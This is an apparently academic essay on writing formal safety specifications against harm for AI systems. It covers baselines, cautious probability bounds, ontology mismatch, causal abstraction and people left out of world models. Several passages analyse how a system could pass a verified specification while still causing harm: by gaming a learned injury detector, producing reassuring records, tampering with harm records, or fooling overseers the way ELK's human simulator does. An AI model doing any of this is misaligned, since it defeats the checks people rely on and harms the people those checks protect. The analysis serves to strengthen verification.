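Limits on bad outcomes work best when those outcomes are rare without the system, but in a model of a whole city they are common. A city of a million people with a yearly death rate of 8 per 1,000 has about 22 deaths a day. If the deaths are independent, the chance of a day without any is roughly 3 in 10 billion, so the probability that somebody dies is almost 1 whatever an AI system does. A limit on that probability can't distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one. Setting a separate limit for each person doesn't help much, because the average resident's chance of dying on a given day is about 22 in a million, already far above a limit of one in a million.

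To get a useful bound, the modeller has to attribute deaths to causes. The modeller can count only events in which the system is physically involved, such as a delivery robot striking someone. A transition model can record collisions in its state, so the specification remains single-world. But this is a crude theory of causation, because it counts a collision with someone who threw himself in front of the robot and misses the death of a patient whose ambulance the robot was blocking.

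A modeller could instead leave out the deaths that the system cannot influence. If no causal path leads from the system's actions to a resident's stroke, she would have had the stroke with or without the system, so it cannot be harm. Equal stroke rates with and without the system do not show that there is no such path, because the system could be causing some strokes and preventing as many others. The modeller needs a causal diagram, and in a city few outcomes stay beyond the system's influence for long. For example, a fleet of robots changes the traffic, which changes who reaches hospital in time.

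The specification could also limit only excess deaths, meaning the expected number with the system minus the expected number without it. This is interventionist harm again. A system that saves three people by killing two others would pass.

### A cautious bound when the world model is uncertain

A proof about bad outcomes still depends on the world model. Bengio and colleagues derive two versions of their cautious bound on harm for cases where the right model is unknown. Let H be 1 if harm occurs and 0 if not. Each candidate theory τ gives a probability that H = 1 for a proposed action, and P(τ | D) is the theory's plausibility given the data D.

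Their simpler bound assumes that the data are independent samples from one fixed distribution and that no two theories predict the same distribution. The verifier looks for the theory that maximises

P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | τ, D, action)

and uses that theory's probability of harm. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most plausible one. Any theory that beats it on the product must then do so by predicting at least as much harm, so the estimate is at least as high as the true probability. However, the theorem doesn't say how much data is enough.

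An AI system's actions affect what it observes, so its data are not independent samples. The verifier therefore ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm among the theories kept. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true theory's probability of harm, however long the system runs. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a required confidence of 99%, α has to be below about 1 in 100,000.

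Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds in a small simulated game with 1,024 possible reward rules. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions and learns from the rewards which rule applies. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of causing an explosion is above a set limit.

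Across 10,000 games per setting, low values of α led to few explosions, but the guardrail blocked almost every action and the agent earned little. Values near 1 blocked few actions and led to frequent explosions. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories' predictions. The theorem covers only the low values, where the system was of little use. The paper lists limiting overcaution as one of its open problems.

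The limit applied to each action separately, so risk also accumulated over a game. Even a guardrail that used the true rule had frequent explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per action. If every action carried that risk, 93% of 25-action games would end in an explosion.

The bounds take the meaning of H as given, and the paper leaves the question of how to produce data about harm to future work. If H means "someone is injured", the estimate is a limit on bad outcomes and has the same problem with background deaths. If H means counterfactual harm, the theories must be structural causal models, and some of them will fit all possible data equally well. The simpler bound then fails, because it needs theories that predict different data.

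The second bound still holds. The three programs that imply harm of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 all reproduce the same survival rates of 50% and 80%, so data never change their relative plausibility. If they start out equally likely and α is small, the verifier keeps all three and reports a harm of 0.2. The death rate under treatment is also 0.2, so here a limit on the cautious estimate of counterfactual harm is as strict as a plain limit on deaths.

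Records of harm can fail too. As long as the records are accurate, data cannot distinguish the theory that H marks harm from the theory that H marks a record of harm. If α is small enough, the verifier probably keeps both theories. If tampering with the records is harmful under the first theory, the verifier can then block the first attempt to tamper, before any data show its effects.

### Two readings of "relative to"

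The choice between single-world and cross-world specifications can depend on a few words. Ammann (2026), in ARIA's revised *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis*, gives as an example of a specification a limit on how likely harm may be "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". One reading is the cross-world formula for Dalrymple's original example:

P(injured if the AI acts, and uninjured if it does nothing) ≤ ε

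But "relative to" can equally well mean a difference between two probabilities:

P(injured if the AI acts) − P(injured if it does nothing) ≤ ε

Suppose that, of every 1,000 customers, an AI controller for a power grid prevents a blackout for 3 and causes one for 2 others. If a blackout is the harmful outcome, the cross-world probability is 0.002 and the difference is −0.001. With a limit of 0.001, the controller fails if the limit applies to the cross-world probability and passes if it applies to the difference. The difference can never exceed the cross-world probability, so a proof that the cross-world probability is within the limit also proves that the difference is, but not the other way round.

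Ammann presents the example as a kind of counterfactual query, which favours the cross-world reading. But the modelling languages the programme aims to support include Markov processes, which are transition models. Such a model gives a definite value for the difference but usually only a range for the cross-world probability.

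## What should harm be measured against?

Counterfactual harm and causal harm each leave a blank that somebody has to fill in. Counterfactual harm needs a default action, and causal harm needs a default utility. The choice can reverse the verdict. In the model that Richens and colleagues built for two treatments with the same recovery rate, these are the shares of patients who die but would have lived under the default:

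| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

Suppose a specification limits harm to 5% of patients. If the default is no treatment, the specification rules out treatment 2 and allows treatment 1. If the default is treatment 2, it does the reverse, although the patients and the drugs are the same.

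*What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) defends a *historical baseline*, which seems to need no such choice. On this view, an event harms someone if and only if it causes her to be worse off than she was before.

### The tip, the golf clubs and the allergy

Beckers and colleagues explain the default utility with two stories about Batman. In one, he considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them. In the other, he considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The stories have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities. Yet Batman seems only to have failed to benefit Robin, while many Americans would say he harmed the waiter, because waiters in the United States depend on tips and almost always get them.

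The default utility can account for the difference. In the United States, the default includes the tip, so a waiter who isn't tipped ends up below it. In European countries where waiters don't expect tips, the default doesn't include one, so keeping the money doesn't harm the waiter. Robin's default doesn't include the clubs either, unless he has been Batman's caddy for years and has received a new set at the start of every season.

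Richens and colleagues handle such cases by measuring harm against a default action. A woman who keeps her own golf clubs does no harm, because keeping them is the default. When a customer has already paid for clubs, the default is to hand them over, so a shop clerk who withholds them harms the customer.

The last case is medical. A doctor prescribes a drug in line with clinical guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than her original illness. Applied to all these cases, the baselines give:

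| Case | Default action | Default utility | Historical baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tip, in the United States | harm, if the default is to tip | harm, if the default includes the tip | no harm |
| No tip, where waiters expect none | no harm | no harm | no harm |
| Batman keeps the golf clubs | no harm, if the default is to keep them | no harm, if the default is having no clubs | no harm |
| Guideline drug triggers an allergy | no harm if the default is the guideline, harm if it is no drug | harm, if the default is her health before the drug | harm |

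The historical baseline gives plausible results for the golf clubs and the allergy, but it doesn't account for why an American waiter would complain, since he is no poorer than before he served the meal. Someone also has to choose how far back "before" is. The customer in the golf shop is worse off than before he paid, but no worse off than a minute before the clerk refused.

Comparing a person's condition before and after an act would also count some helpful acts as harmful. Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* describes a patient whose disease is getting steadily worse. A treatment slows her decline, so it helps her even though she is worse off after it than before. Zhou's definition avoids this mistake because the disease, not the treatment, caused her decline.

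Zhou takes no position on what causation is and relies on common-sense judgements about it. A specification can't rely on such judgements, so its author would need a formal definition of causation. One option is to use causal harm and set the default utility to the person's utility just before the action. Beckers and colleagues allow the default to vary with the context, so the historical baseline becomes roughly one more choice of default utility.

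Immerman also rejects the causal version of the historical baseline. If you push someone out of the path of a car and she skins her knee, you have caused her to be worse off than she was a moment before, but overall you have benefited her. This is less of a problem for Zhou, who is defining harm in some respect, since a skinned knee is surely a harm in some respect. But a specification that prohibited every such harm would prohibit the push.

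### Can following the default do harm?

Beckers and colleagues use the allergy example to object to measuring harm against a default action. If the guidelines set the default, the doctor has taken the default action, so the harm is zero whatever happens to the patient.

Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, not the morally preferable action. They think the wording of a question usually implies a default. For example, people who ask whether a drug hurt a patient are comparing it with no drug. If a doctor neglects to give the standard treatment and the patient dies, the natural comparison is with giving it. For a passer-by with no duty of care, the default is to do nothing.

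This is a good reply for people judging one case at a time, since they can choose the default that suits their question. But a specification fixes the default in advance, so a system can achieve zero harm by always taking the default action. If a hospital's default is its current guideline, an AI system that copies the guideline will pass even if following it kills patients.

Immerman gives a further reason not to use duties as a baseline. If a parent injures a dog by throwing a rock to stop it from attacking a toddler, the parent has obviously harmed the dog. But the parent was obliged to throw the rock, so there is no harm relative to what the parent ought to have done. Similarly, a police officer who answers an accusation of harm by saying he was doing his job is excusing the harm rather than denying it, but a guideline default would imply that he did no harm.

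### Robbing someone who stays above the default

If harm requires falling below a default utility, nobody can harm a person who stays above it. Richens and colleagues mention a lottery winner who loses half her winnings to a thief. She is still rich, so the theft doesn't count as harm under any ordinary default. Setting the default to her wealth just before the theft would solve this.

They also describe a robbery for which that solution doesn't work. Bob has $1. Alice hacks into his credit card and steals $K, and his colleague Eve takes pity on him and gives him $K. Bob ends up with the $1 he started with, so if the default is $1, Alice did no harm. With utility measured in dollars, the formula for the amount of causal harm gives

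max{0, min(d, 1 + K) − 1}

where d is the default. For the harm to equal the theft, d must be at least 1 + K, which is $51 for a theft of $50 and $501 for a theft of $500. Nobody could set that default without knowing how much Alice was going to steal.

The basic formula for counterfactual harm does no better. If Alice had not stolen the money, Eve would not have given Bob any, and he would still have had $1. Richens and colleagues get a harm of K only with their path-specific version, which holds Eve's gift fixed. A specification writer could instead assess Bob's finances after the theft but before the gift. But a rule that assessed everyone that early would count a surgeon's first incision as harm.

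Raising the default utility causes a different problem, because it can count a failure to help as harm. Suppose Eve is planning to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who doesn't know about the plan and owes Bob nothing, decides not to give him her clubs, and Eve robs him. For Eve to have harmed Bob, the default utility must be higher than his utility after the robbery. But then Alice harmed him too, because he would have been better off if she had given him the clubs. If harm is instead measured against a default action, and Alice's is to keep her clubs, her harm is zero.

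An AI assistant with millions of users could often prevent misfortunes like Bob's. If the default utility were set high enough for the robbers to count as causing harm, the assistant would also count as harming everyone it could have saved. It then could not meet a specification that requires a very low probability of harm, however carefully it behaved.

### When does doing nothing begin?

Dalrymple's example of a specification compares the AI system with doing nothing, and Immerman argues for this baseline in general. On the *worse than nothing* account, you harm someone if you leave her worse off than if you had done nothing to her. Comparing an action with what the agent would otherwise have done is less reliable. In one well-known example, a man uses anger-management techniques and only chokes someone he would otherwise have dismembered, so the choking counts as a benefit. A developer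 who compares a new system with a dangerous old one could likewise mistake harm for a benefit.

In *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg argue that the account fails when an agent does several things at once. Suppose an AI system calls an ambulance for a patient and at the same moment publishes her medical records. If it had done nothing, she would have died, so under the account, publishing the records would not count as harming her. To avoid this, a specification could assess the two actions separately, with a default for each.

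It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means for a machine that is already running. If a self-driving car's controller stops sending commands on a motorway, the car may leave the road at the next bend, and almost any way of driving looks harmless compared with that. Doing nothing could mean sending no commands, repeating the last one or bringing the car to a controlled stop, so the specification has to define it.

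A specification that measures harm against inaction also has to say when the inaction starts. On Immerman's account, it covers the same period as the action being judged. Suppose someone poisons your drink, then changes their mind and knocks the glass out of your hand, slightly injuring you. On this account, knocking the glass away benefits you, because you would have drunk the poison if the poisoner had done nothing at that moment. If a specification judged only the latest action, an AI system could likewise get credit for rescuing people from dangers it had created.

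The baseline matters even more once people rely on a system. Suppose a hospital installs an AI alarm that detects when patients deteriorate at night. Previously, nurses made regular rounds, and 4 in every 10,000 patients died in emergencies that nobody noticed in time. The alarm reduced this to 2, and the hospital stopped the rounds. If the alarm went silent tonight, 20 in every 10,000 would die this way. The developer wants to switch to a cheaper version, which would result in 8 such deaths per 10,000.

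Assume that the most fragile patients are the same in every scenario, so anyone who would die at a lower death rate would also die at a higher one. The counterfactual harm per 10,000 patients is then:

| Option | Deaths | Harm compared with never installing the alarm | Harm compared with the alarm going silent tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current version | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to the cheaper version | 8 | 4 | 0 |
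| Turn the alarm off | 20 | 16 | 0 |

With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the cheaper version fails if the default is that the alarm was never installed, but passes if the default is that the alarm goes silent tonight. Turning the alarm off also passes under the second default, because it is the same as that default. The more the hospital depends on the alarm, the worse the second default becomes, and the easier it is for a bad replacement to pass.

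The earlier starting point also has a drawback. After ten years, the world model would have to describe the hospital as it would be if it had kept its night rounds throughout, and nobody could check that description against a real hospital.

Even with a good baseline, a rule against harm may not require a system to keep working. Immerman suggests that neglecting a pet may be very wrong without being a harm, because the owner only fails to help it. If the hospital wants the alarm to stay on, it is safest to make that a separate requirement.

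### Does context supply the baseline?

In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Klocksiem (2012) argues that harm essentially involves a counterfactual comparison, and that these comparisons depend on context, as counterfactual statements typically do. This fits the formal definitions well, since specifying a default writes the context into the formula. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* similarly holds that each situation raises a question about someone's interests, and that only some alternatives are relevant to that question.

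Alastair Norcross goes further, concluding from the role of context that fundamentally no acts harm anyone. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him. A verifier needs an explicit alternative to measure harm against, whichever view is right.

In *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), Klocksiem separates whether a harm occurred from whether someone is responsible for it. When Batman keeps the golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin, Robin suffers a harm because he would have been better off with them. But Batman has not *done* Robin harm, because Batman is neither causally nor morally responsible for it.

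Carlson, Johansson and Risberg reply in *Doing Harm* (2023) that if you do something that is a harm to someone, you harm her, just as anyone who performs a kick kicks. They also describe a more generous Batman, who has bought two sets of clubs. He gives Robin the slightly worse set, but would otherwise have given him the better one. Robin is much better off than before, yet Klocksiem's view implies that Batman did him harm, because Batman played an active part in Robin's getting the worse clubs.

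The formal definitions can avoid this result by taking "give nothing" as the default action, which makes the gift purely a benefit. Klocksiem's distinction would not save a specification writer any work, because he makes moral responsibility depend on what the agent was obliged to do. The writer would have to formalise obligations instead of choosing a default.

Wingårdh thinks most objections to counterfactual accounts are limited because they concern special cases. The more serious problem, on this view, is that in most ordinary cases there is no truth about whether the victim would have been better off without the harm, or without any state of affairs it caused.

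A default action can remove one possible source of this indeterminacy. "If the thief had not taken the money" doesn't specify what the thief would have done instead, and a default does. But neither the default nor context can settle how everybody else would have reacted. The structural equations have to specify those reactions, and if Wingårdh is right, there is often no fact that makes the specification correct.

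### What the author must write down, and who should choose

A specification against harm needs a default action or default utility for each kind of situation, because expectations vary, as they do among waiters in different countries. If the default is to do nothing, the specification must also define what the system does while inactive and when the inaction begins. It must also set a time for assessing the outcome, which determines whether later compensation can cancel a loss.

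Neither definition includes a rule for making these choices. Richens and colleagues leave the default to the practitioner. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method and expect reasonable people to disagree.

In one of their examples, an AI system reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. Her family and the hospital each argue for the baseline that serves their interests. The family compares the outcome with what would have happened if a human had read the scan, and says that the system harmed her. The hospital says that using the system is the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant.

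Developers also have an interest in which default is chosen. Beckers and colleagues report that the law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland recommended making manufacturers, rather than drivers, legally responsible when self-driving cars crash. A manufacturer that also chose the default could pick one under which its cars do no harm. It would be more legitimate for a regulator or professional body to choose the default after hearing from the people who rely on the system, and to publish it before verification starts.

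If the parties can't agree on one default, the specification can require the system to stay within the limit for each default on a short list. Richens and colleagues found it undesirable in their examples to take the largest harm over all possible defaults, but a list can leave out unreasonable defaults. In the hospital, a limit of 1 in 10,000 for both starting points would allow the current alarm but not the cheaper version or turning the alarm off. For the two treatments, a limit of 20% for all three defaults would allow either treatment but not leaving patients untreated. A limit of 10% would rule out all three options.

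## What if the model's variables do not capture what people mean by harm?

A default gives a baseline to compare an outcome with, but someone still has to specify which outcomes leave a person worse off. A specification about harm uses words such as "injured", "deceived" and "without consent", but the world model may contain only molecules, prices or the learned features of a neural network. This gap is called an *ontology mismatch*, where an ontology is the set of things a model can describe.

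In the formal definitions, the mismatch arises in the outcome variable O and the utility attached to it. The small examples, such as Bob and the safety fence, avoid it because their modellers wrote injuries directly into the equations. A world model built from physics would instead give positions and forces, and somebody would have to write a function g that converts those into a number for how well off Bob is. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that modellers can always package a set of outcomes into a single variable without loss of generality. This is mathematically true, but g does the packaging, so the meaning of "harm" depends entirely on g. If g is wrong, the verifier can handle the defaults, causes and probabilities correctly and still prove a bound on something other than harm.

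### Concepts with no counterpart in the model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces its classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the goal may refer to nothing in the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. GS AI could face one whenever scientists improve a world model after somebody has written the specification.

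De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and applying the original utility function to those. The method searches for translations in both directions that let each model predict the other's behaviour and observations as closely as possible. In the test case, an agent believes that a corridor has four cells, then discovers that it has five. Its goal is to stand at the right-hand end, and the translation preserves that goal. The middle cell of the new corridor maps to the second and third cells of the old one, with a probability of about one half each.

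The right-hand end is an easy case because the agent can see when it has arrived. Suppose the original specification had forbidden the third of the four cells because the floor there was weak. The translation would forbid the fourth of the five cells and half-forbid the middle one. Comparing the two models cannot reveal where the floor is actually weak, because that depends on the building. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large ontologies.

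Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that this difficulty is inherent in human values. People care about things they infer rather than observe. For example, they want a smiling stranger to be happy, not just to look happy. Some of these things may not exist, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts. An AI system that relies on people's own model of the world inherits their mistakes, but a system with a better model may have no variable for what they value.

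The difficulty is worse for some kinds of harm than for others. Wentworth thinks some concepts, such as "tree", pick out patterns that even an alien could recognise. "Broken leg" is probably also such a concept. Consent and deception depend on what people believe and intend, so they are much harder to find in a model of physical events.

### Writing the definition by hand

In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, Dalrymple (2023) proposes using science to connect human concepts to physics. AI systems of roughly human ability would help formalise scientific models, from quantum chemistry to atmospheric dynamics, and the relations between each level of description and the next. People could then write specifications in high-level terms whose basis in physical events has been explained. Dalrymple would specify only the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a few limited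 tasks, rather than everything people value. Dalrymple concedes that even this is hard, mainly because it requires linking human concepts to physical mechanisms.

Physical definitions of harm should still apply after powerful AI systems have changed the world, when patterns in old data may not. However, they leave out some harms. For example, a rule that limits how hard a robot may press on anyone is easy to formalise but doesn't stop the robot from locking someone in a hot room. More physical detail doesn't always fill such gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physical dynamics is not enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

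A commenter beneath Dalrymple's list raised a harder case, in which AI-generated propaganda makes everyone "effectively insane". Recognising this seems to require knowing which arguments mislead people. Dalrymple replied that the specification could avoid the question by penalising plans that make the world diverge from how it would have gone without powerful AI. The world model would also treat human behaviour as very uncertain, so the best way to limit divergence would be to leave people alone. The commenter then asked how to define divergence when every useful action has countless side effects. Any definition also needs a list of variables, and a change in people's beliefs counts as divergence only if the list includes beliefs or something they affect.

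### Learning the definition from examples

If nobody can define injury, a neural network could learn to recognize it from labelled cases. Dalrymple and colleagues describe specifications that are written in logic at the top level but use neural networks to define some of the terms. A formula might require that N(s) = 0 in every state s the system brings about, where N is a network trained to output 1 when someone is injured.

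A proof of this formula is a proof about N. Its relation to real injuries is

P(injury) ≤ P(N = 1) + P(injury and N = 0)

The verifier can bound the first term on the right. The second term is the probability that an injury occurs and the network misses it, and the proof does not bound it. Developers can estimate the network's error rate from test data, but that estimate applies only to situations like those in the data, and the AI system's policy affects which situations arise.

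Optimisation makes this worse. Suppose a planner considers a million plans, 10,000 of which would injure someone, and the network never raises a false alarm but misses one injurious plan in 1,000. Then 10 injurious plans pass, along with 990,000 harmless ones. A planner that chose among these at random would injure someone about once in 99,000 attempts. But if those 10 plans are the fastest because they cut corners, a planner that always takes the fastest plan will injure someone every time, even though the proof that N = 0 is valid. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate, especially for systems good at planning.

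Perfect scores on the training data would not guarantee that N had learned the right concept. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the plans by these forecasts. A plan that puts a fake diamond in the vault, or tampers with the camera, could look just as good as one that keeps the diamond safe. The natural remedy is to use cases simple enough for people to label correctly to train a second component, the *reporter*, which answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state.

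Two different reporters would fit those labels. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human terms, for example by using what is at each position (x, y, z) to work out whether the diamond is in the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answer unless the person would be fooled. If the labels contain mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

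A network trained to recognise injuries has the same problem. It may learn to detect whatever would look like an injury to someone reading the patient's records, in which case a hospital's AI system could satisfy the specification by producing reassuring records. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's state as a possible remedy. But a reporter can earn that reward by using the state as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would consider possible, which would make its answers more varied but no more honest.

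Developers could also train several networks and require the system to satisfy all of them. This helps if at least one has learned the right concept, but networks trained on the same labels may make the same mistakes.

### Auditing parts that an AI system has composed

In a third approach, AI systems assemble the specification from parts that people have checked. Dalrymple's list relies on this kind of division of labour. People might be able to check the ontology and the specification even if they cannot check a superhuman plan, since scientific principles are usually much simpler than engineering blueprints.

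Definitions that each seem reasonable can combine into a bad specification. Suppose auditors approve three definitions: an injury is tissue damage above a certain threshold, consent is a signed form, and harm is injury without consent. All three seem reasonable for a hospital, where surgeons cut patients who have consented. Together, they allow an AI system to injure anyone it can persuade to sign, because the injury would not count as harm.

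Auditors are more likely to notice from an example than from the formulas that a model's variables do not capture what people mean by harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems generate cases on which two candidate specifications disagree. Dalrymple would also show people simulated consequences, but only to find safety properties that the specification's writers had forgotten. Policies would not be optimised for people's approval, which removes the usual incentive to fool people.

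However, an audit cannot make a vague concept precise. For instance, people disagree about whether someone who reluctantly follows bad advice has been harmed. Someone writing a specification can handle borderline cases by defining harm broadly enough to cover every real case, even if the definition also covers some events that aren't harmful. A proof that events meeting the definition are rare then also shows that real harm is rare.

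### Applying the concepts to the alternative world

A broad definition is no longer cautious when the specification limits counterfactual harm. Suppose an AI system injures a patient who would have been fine if it had done nothing. If the definition of injury is so broad that it also covers her condition in the alternative world, she counts as injured either way and the harm is zero. A sound upper bound needs a broad definition for the actual world and a narrow one, covering only clear injuries, for the alternative:

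P(harm) ≤ P(broad injury if the AI acts, and no narrow injury if it does nothing)

The vaguer the concept, the further apart the two definitions are and the looser the bound. The bound can then be positive even when doing nothing is compared with itself, because a borderline condition counts as an injury in one world but not in the other.

A further problem with learned definitions is that the alternative world may be unlike anything in the training data. A network trained on records from hospitals with an AI alarm would have to recognise injuries in a hospital that had never installed one. Causal harm can require judgements about cases even further from the training data, such as how Batman fares if a cannonball hits him while he is alive but does not kill him.

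The strangeness comes partly from how people imagine alternatives. Soto observes in *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* that people change one variable in their own picture of the world, such as yesterday's weather, and work out what follows. Often no single physical change corresponds to this. If a modeller replaces some clear air with a rain cloud, people will notice a cloud appearing from nowhere, which they never asked about. To represent Mr Smith winning the last election, the modeller could change the vote count, but people might suspect a mistake. Changing the votes would surprise the voters, and changing the voters' minds would require many more decisions. Soto concludes that the hard part of making sense of counterfactuals is matching human concepts to physical reality.

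This is more of a problem for causal harm than for counterfactual harm. Calculating counterfactual harm requires changing only the system's own action, such as a motor command or a text message, which a physical model can represent exactly. Calculating causal harm also requires holding facts fixed, such as "the cannonball did not kill him", which many different arrangements of molecules could make true. A specification against deception has the same problem if its default is "the user was not deceived", so its author would do better to use a particular message as the default.

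### Merging variables

A hand-written g and Dalrymple's links between levels of description both have to simplify a detailed model without losing what matters. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes three operations for doing this: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable.

Carelessly merging variables can change whether an action counts as a cause of harm. Suppose a patient is allergic to drug A but not to drug B. The default is to give her B, but an AI system gives her A and she has a reaction. In a model with a variable for each drug, giving A rather than B caused the reaction, and the system harmed her. If a modeller merges the two variables into "number of doses", the action and the default both become "one dose". The counterfactual harm is then zero by definition, and nobody can express in this model the claim that giving A rather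 than B caused the reaction.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives conditions that rule out this merger. Let τ be the function that translates states of the detailed model into states of the simple one. The simple model is a *τ-abstraction* only if two methods give the same result in every context and for every allowed intervention. The first is to intervene in the detailed model and translate the result. The second is to translate the context and the intervention, then solve the simple model. The merged drug model fails because two interventions that both translate to "one dose" have different effects on the same patient.

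A τ-abstraction preserves expected counterfactual harm if the action and the default action are both on the allowed list and utility depends only on variables kept in the simple model. Counterfactual harm is calculated only from the outcomes of those two actions in each context, and these outcomes are the same in both models.

Weaker tests do not preserve the amount of harm a model implies. An *exact transformation* requires only that the probabilities of outcomes match after each allowed intervention. The three programs that reproduce the same survival rates can therefore be exact transformations of one another, although they imply different amounts of harm. Beckers and Halpern construct two completely unrelated models that are exact transformations of each other, and *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) finds that several counterintuitive translations between the same two models can pass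 the test.

The list of allowed interventions also matters. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, a simple model replaces 99 individual voters with the vote totals of three groups. It correctly predicts the effects of two campaign advertisements, but none of its interventions corresponds to changing one person's vote. A proof in the simple model could cover an AI system that chooses which advertisements to run, but not one that deceives voters one at a time.

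Beckers and Halpern expect the most useful abstractions to be *constructive*, meaning that each variable in the simple model summarises a separate cluster of detailed variables. Concepts such as pain and consent may not correspond to separate clusters of variables in a detailed model of a brain. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of abstractions that meet strong conditions without such clusters, so a concept that matches no cluster isn't necessarily a bad one.

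### When a faithful summary changes who caused what

The full definition of causal harm relies on actual causation, and even a τ-abstraction can change what counts as an actual cause. The coarser model of Batman's death omits the variables for his heart stopping and the cannonball killing him, and in that model the heart attack is only part of a cause. The model is still a τ-abstraction of the detailed one, as long as the allowed interventions don't involve the missing variables. A developer could therefore avoid a finding of causal harm by leaving out the variables that record how a death came about.

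*Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) suggests that added variables matter when they create new causal paths, as in preemption. Models without preemption can be more stable. Engineers use fault trees to trace a system's failure back to failures of its parts, and *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) studies trees that use only AND and OR. Under the version of actual causation that Beckers and colleagues adapted for causal harm, the verdicts for these trees depend only on which combinations of basic failures make the system fail, not on how the tree arranges them.

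The arrangement of the equation does matter under Halpern and Pearl's original definition. In Caltais and colleagues' main example, a canal lock in Utrecht fails to open for migrating fish if the electricity fails, or if the public and the lock operator both fail to raise the alert. Suppose the electricity fails and the public misses a fish, but the operator sees it. The public's lapse is not a cause of the lock's failure if the equation is written as "electricity fails or (public fails and operator fails)". But it becomes a cause if the equation is written in the logically equivalent form "(electricity or public fails) and (electricity or operator fails)", with a variable for each bracket.

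Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that adding variables to a model can switch an event between cause and non-cause infinitely often, even if the relations among the existing variables stay the same. If the test for causation considers only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened, then, under suitable assumptions about normality, extra variables can turn a cause into a non-cause but never the reverse. That would suit safety proofs, because a proof that an action caused nothing bad would still hold in a more detailed model. But Halpern proves the one-way result for an earlier definition of causation, and whoever writes the specification would also have to rank possible worlds by how normal they are.

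For a safety proof that uses a simplified model, finding no cause in that model would have to guarantee that the detailed model contains none. Existing methods for finding causes in simplified models offer the opposite guarantee. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves that any cause its method finds in a simplified model is also a cause in the detailed model. This guarantee is useful for investigating an accident, when people want to be sure that a reported cause is real. However, the method may miss a cause if the simplified model is too coarse, and it then has to add detail and try again.

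## What does a proof say about people the model leaves out?

Both definitions of harm concern a particular person. Beckers and colleagues define when an action harms an agent *ag*, and the model must include an outcome variable, a utility function and a default utility for that agent. Richens and colleagues call the affected person "the user". Someone without an outcome variable cannot appear in either formula, so a proof that a system harms nobody covers only the people its modellers included.

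A definition of harm that covers only the user leaves out third parties, though it is a natural choice for a product with customers. If someone asks an AI assistant to write a scam email, the user may well be better off with the email, and the formal model has no variable for the victim.

### The village downstream

Suppose an AI controller runs the water plant of a town with 20,000 residents. The plant's filters trap arsenic, and rinsing them leaves contaminated water, which the controller can store in a tank or release into the river. The world model covers the plant, the pipes and the health of every resident of the town, but it has no variable for a village of 300 people downstream who drink from the river.

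The specification requires the yearly probability of harming any resident to be below 1 in a million. In the model, this probability is 3 in a million if the controller stores the water, because it could leak into the town's supply, and 0.2 in a million if the controller releases the water. The verifier therefore rejects storage and certifies the release.

The proof is valid, and the model may be a sound over-approximation of everything that happens in the town. But no term in the formula refers to the villagers, so the proof doesn't show whether the arsenic poisons them. The omission also led the specification to rule out the option that was safe for them. Optimisation makes such results more likely, because harm to people outside the model doesn't count against a plan. *Towards Safe World Models*, by Wang and colleagues, notes that a planner can find no violations in its model and still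 be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event.

### Can anyone know that nothing relevant is missing?

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification and, if feasible, to over-approximate them conservatively. They add that the model need not be complete, since the right level of detail depends on the specification and the context.

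Whether the water plant meets the requirement depends on what "relevant" means. If the specification protects only the town's residents, the village is irrelevant and the plant meets the requirement. If the specification protects everyone, the plant fails the requirement, but the verifier cannot detect this because "everyone" in its calculation means everyone in the model. The formal definition in the paper's appendix leaves the requirement out. It requires only that the verifier's result for a given policy, world model and specification lie in a permitted range. This omission is understandable, since no calculation inside a model can compare the model with the world.

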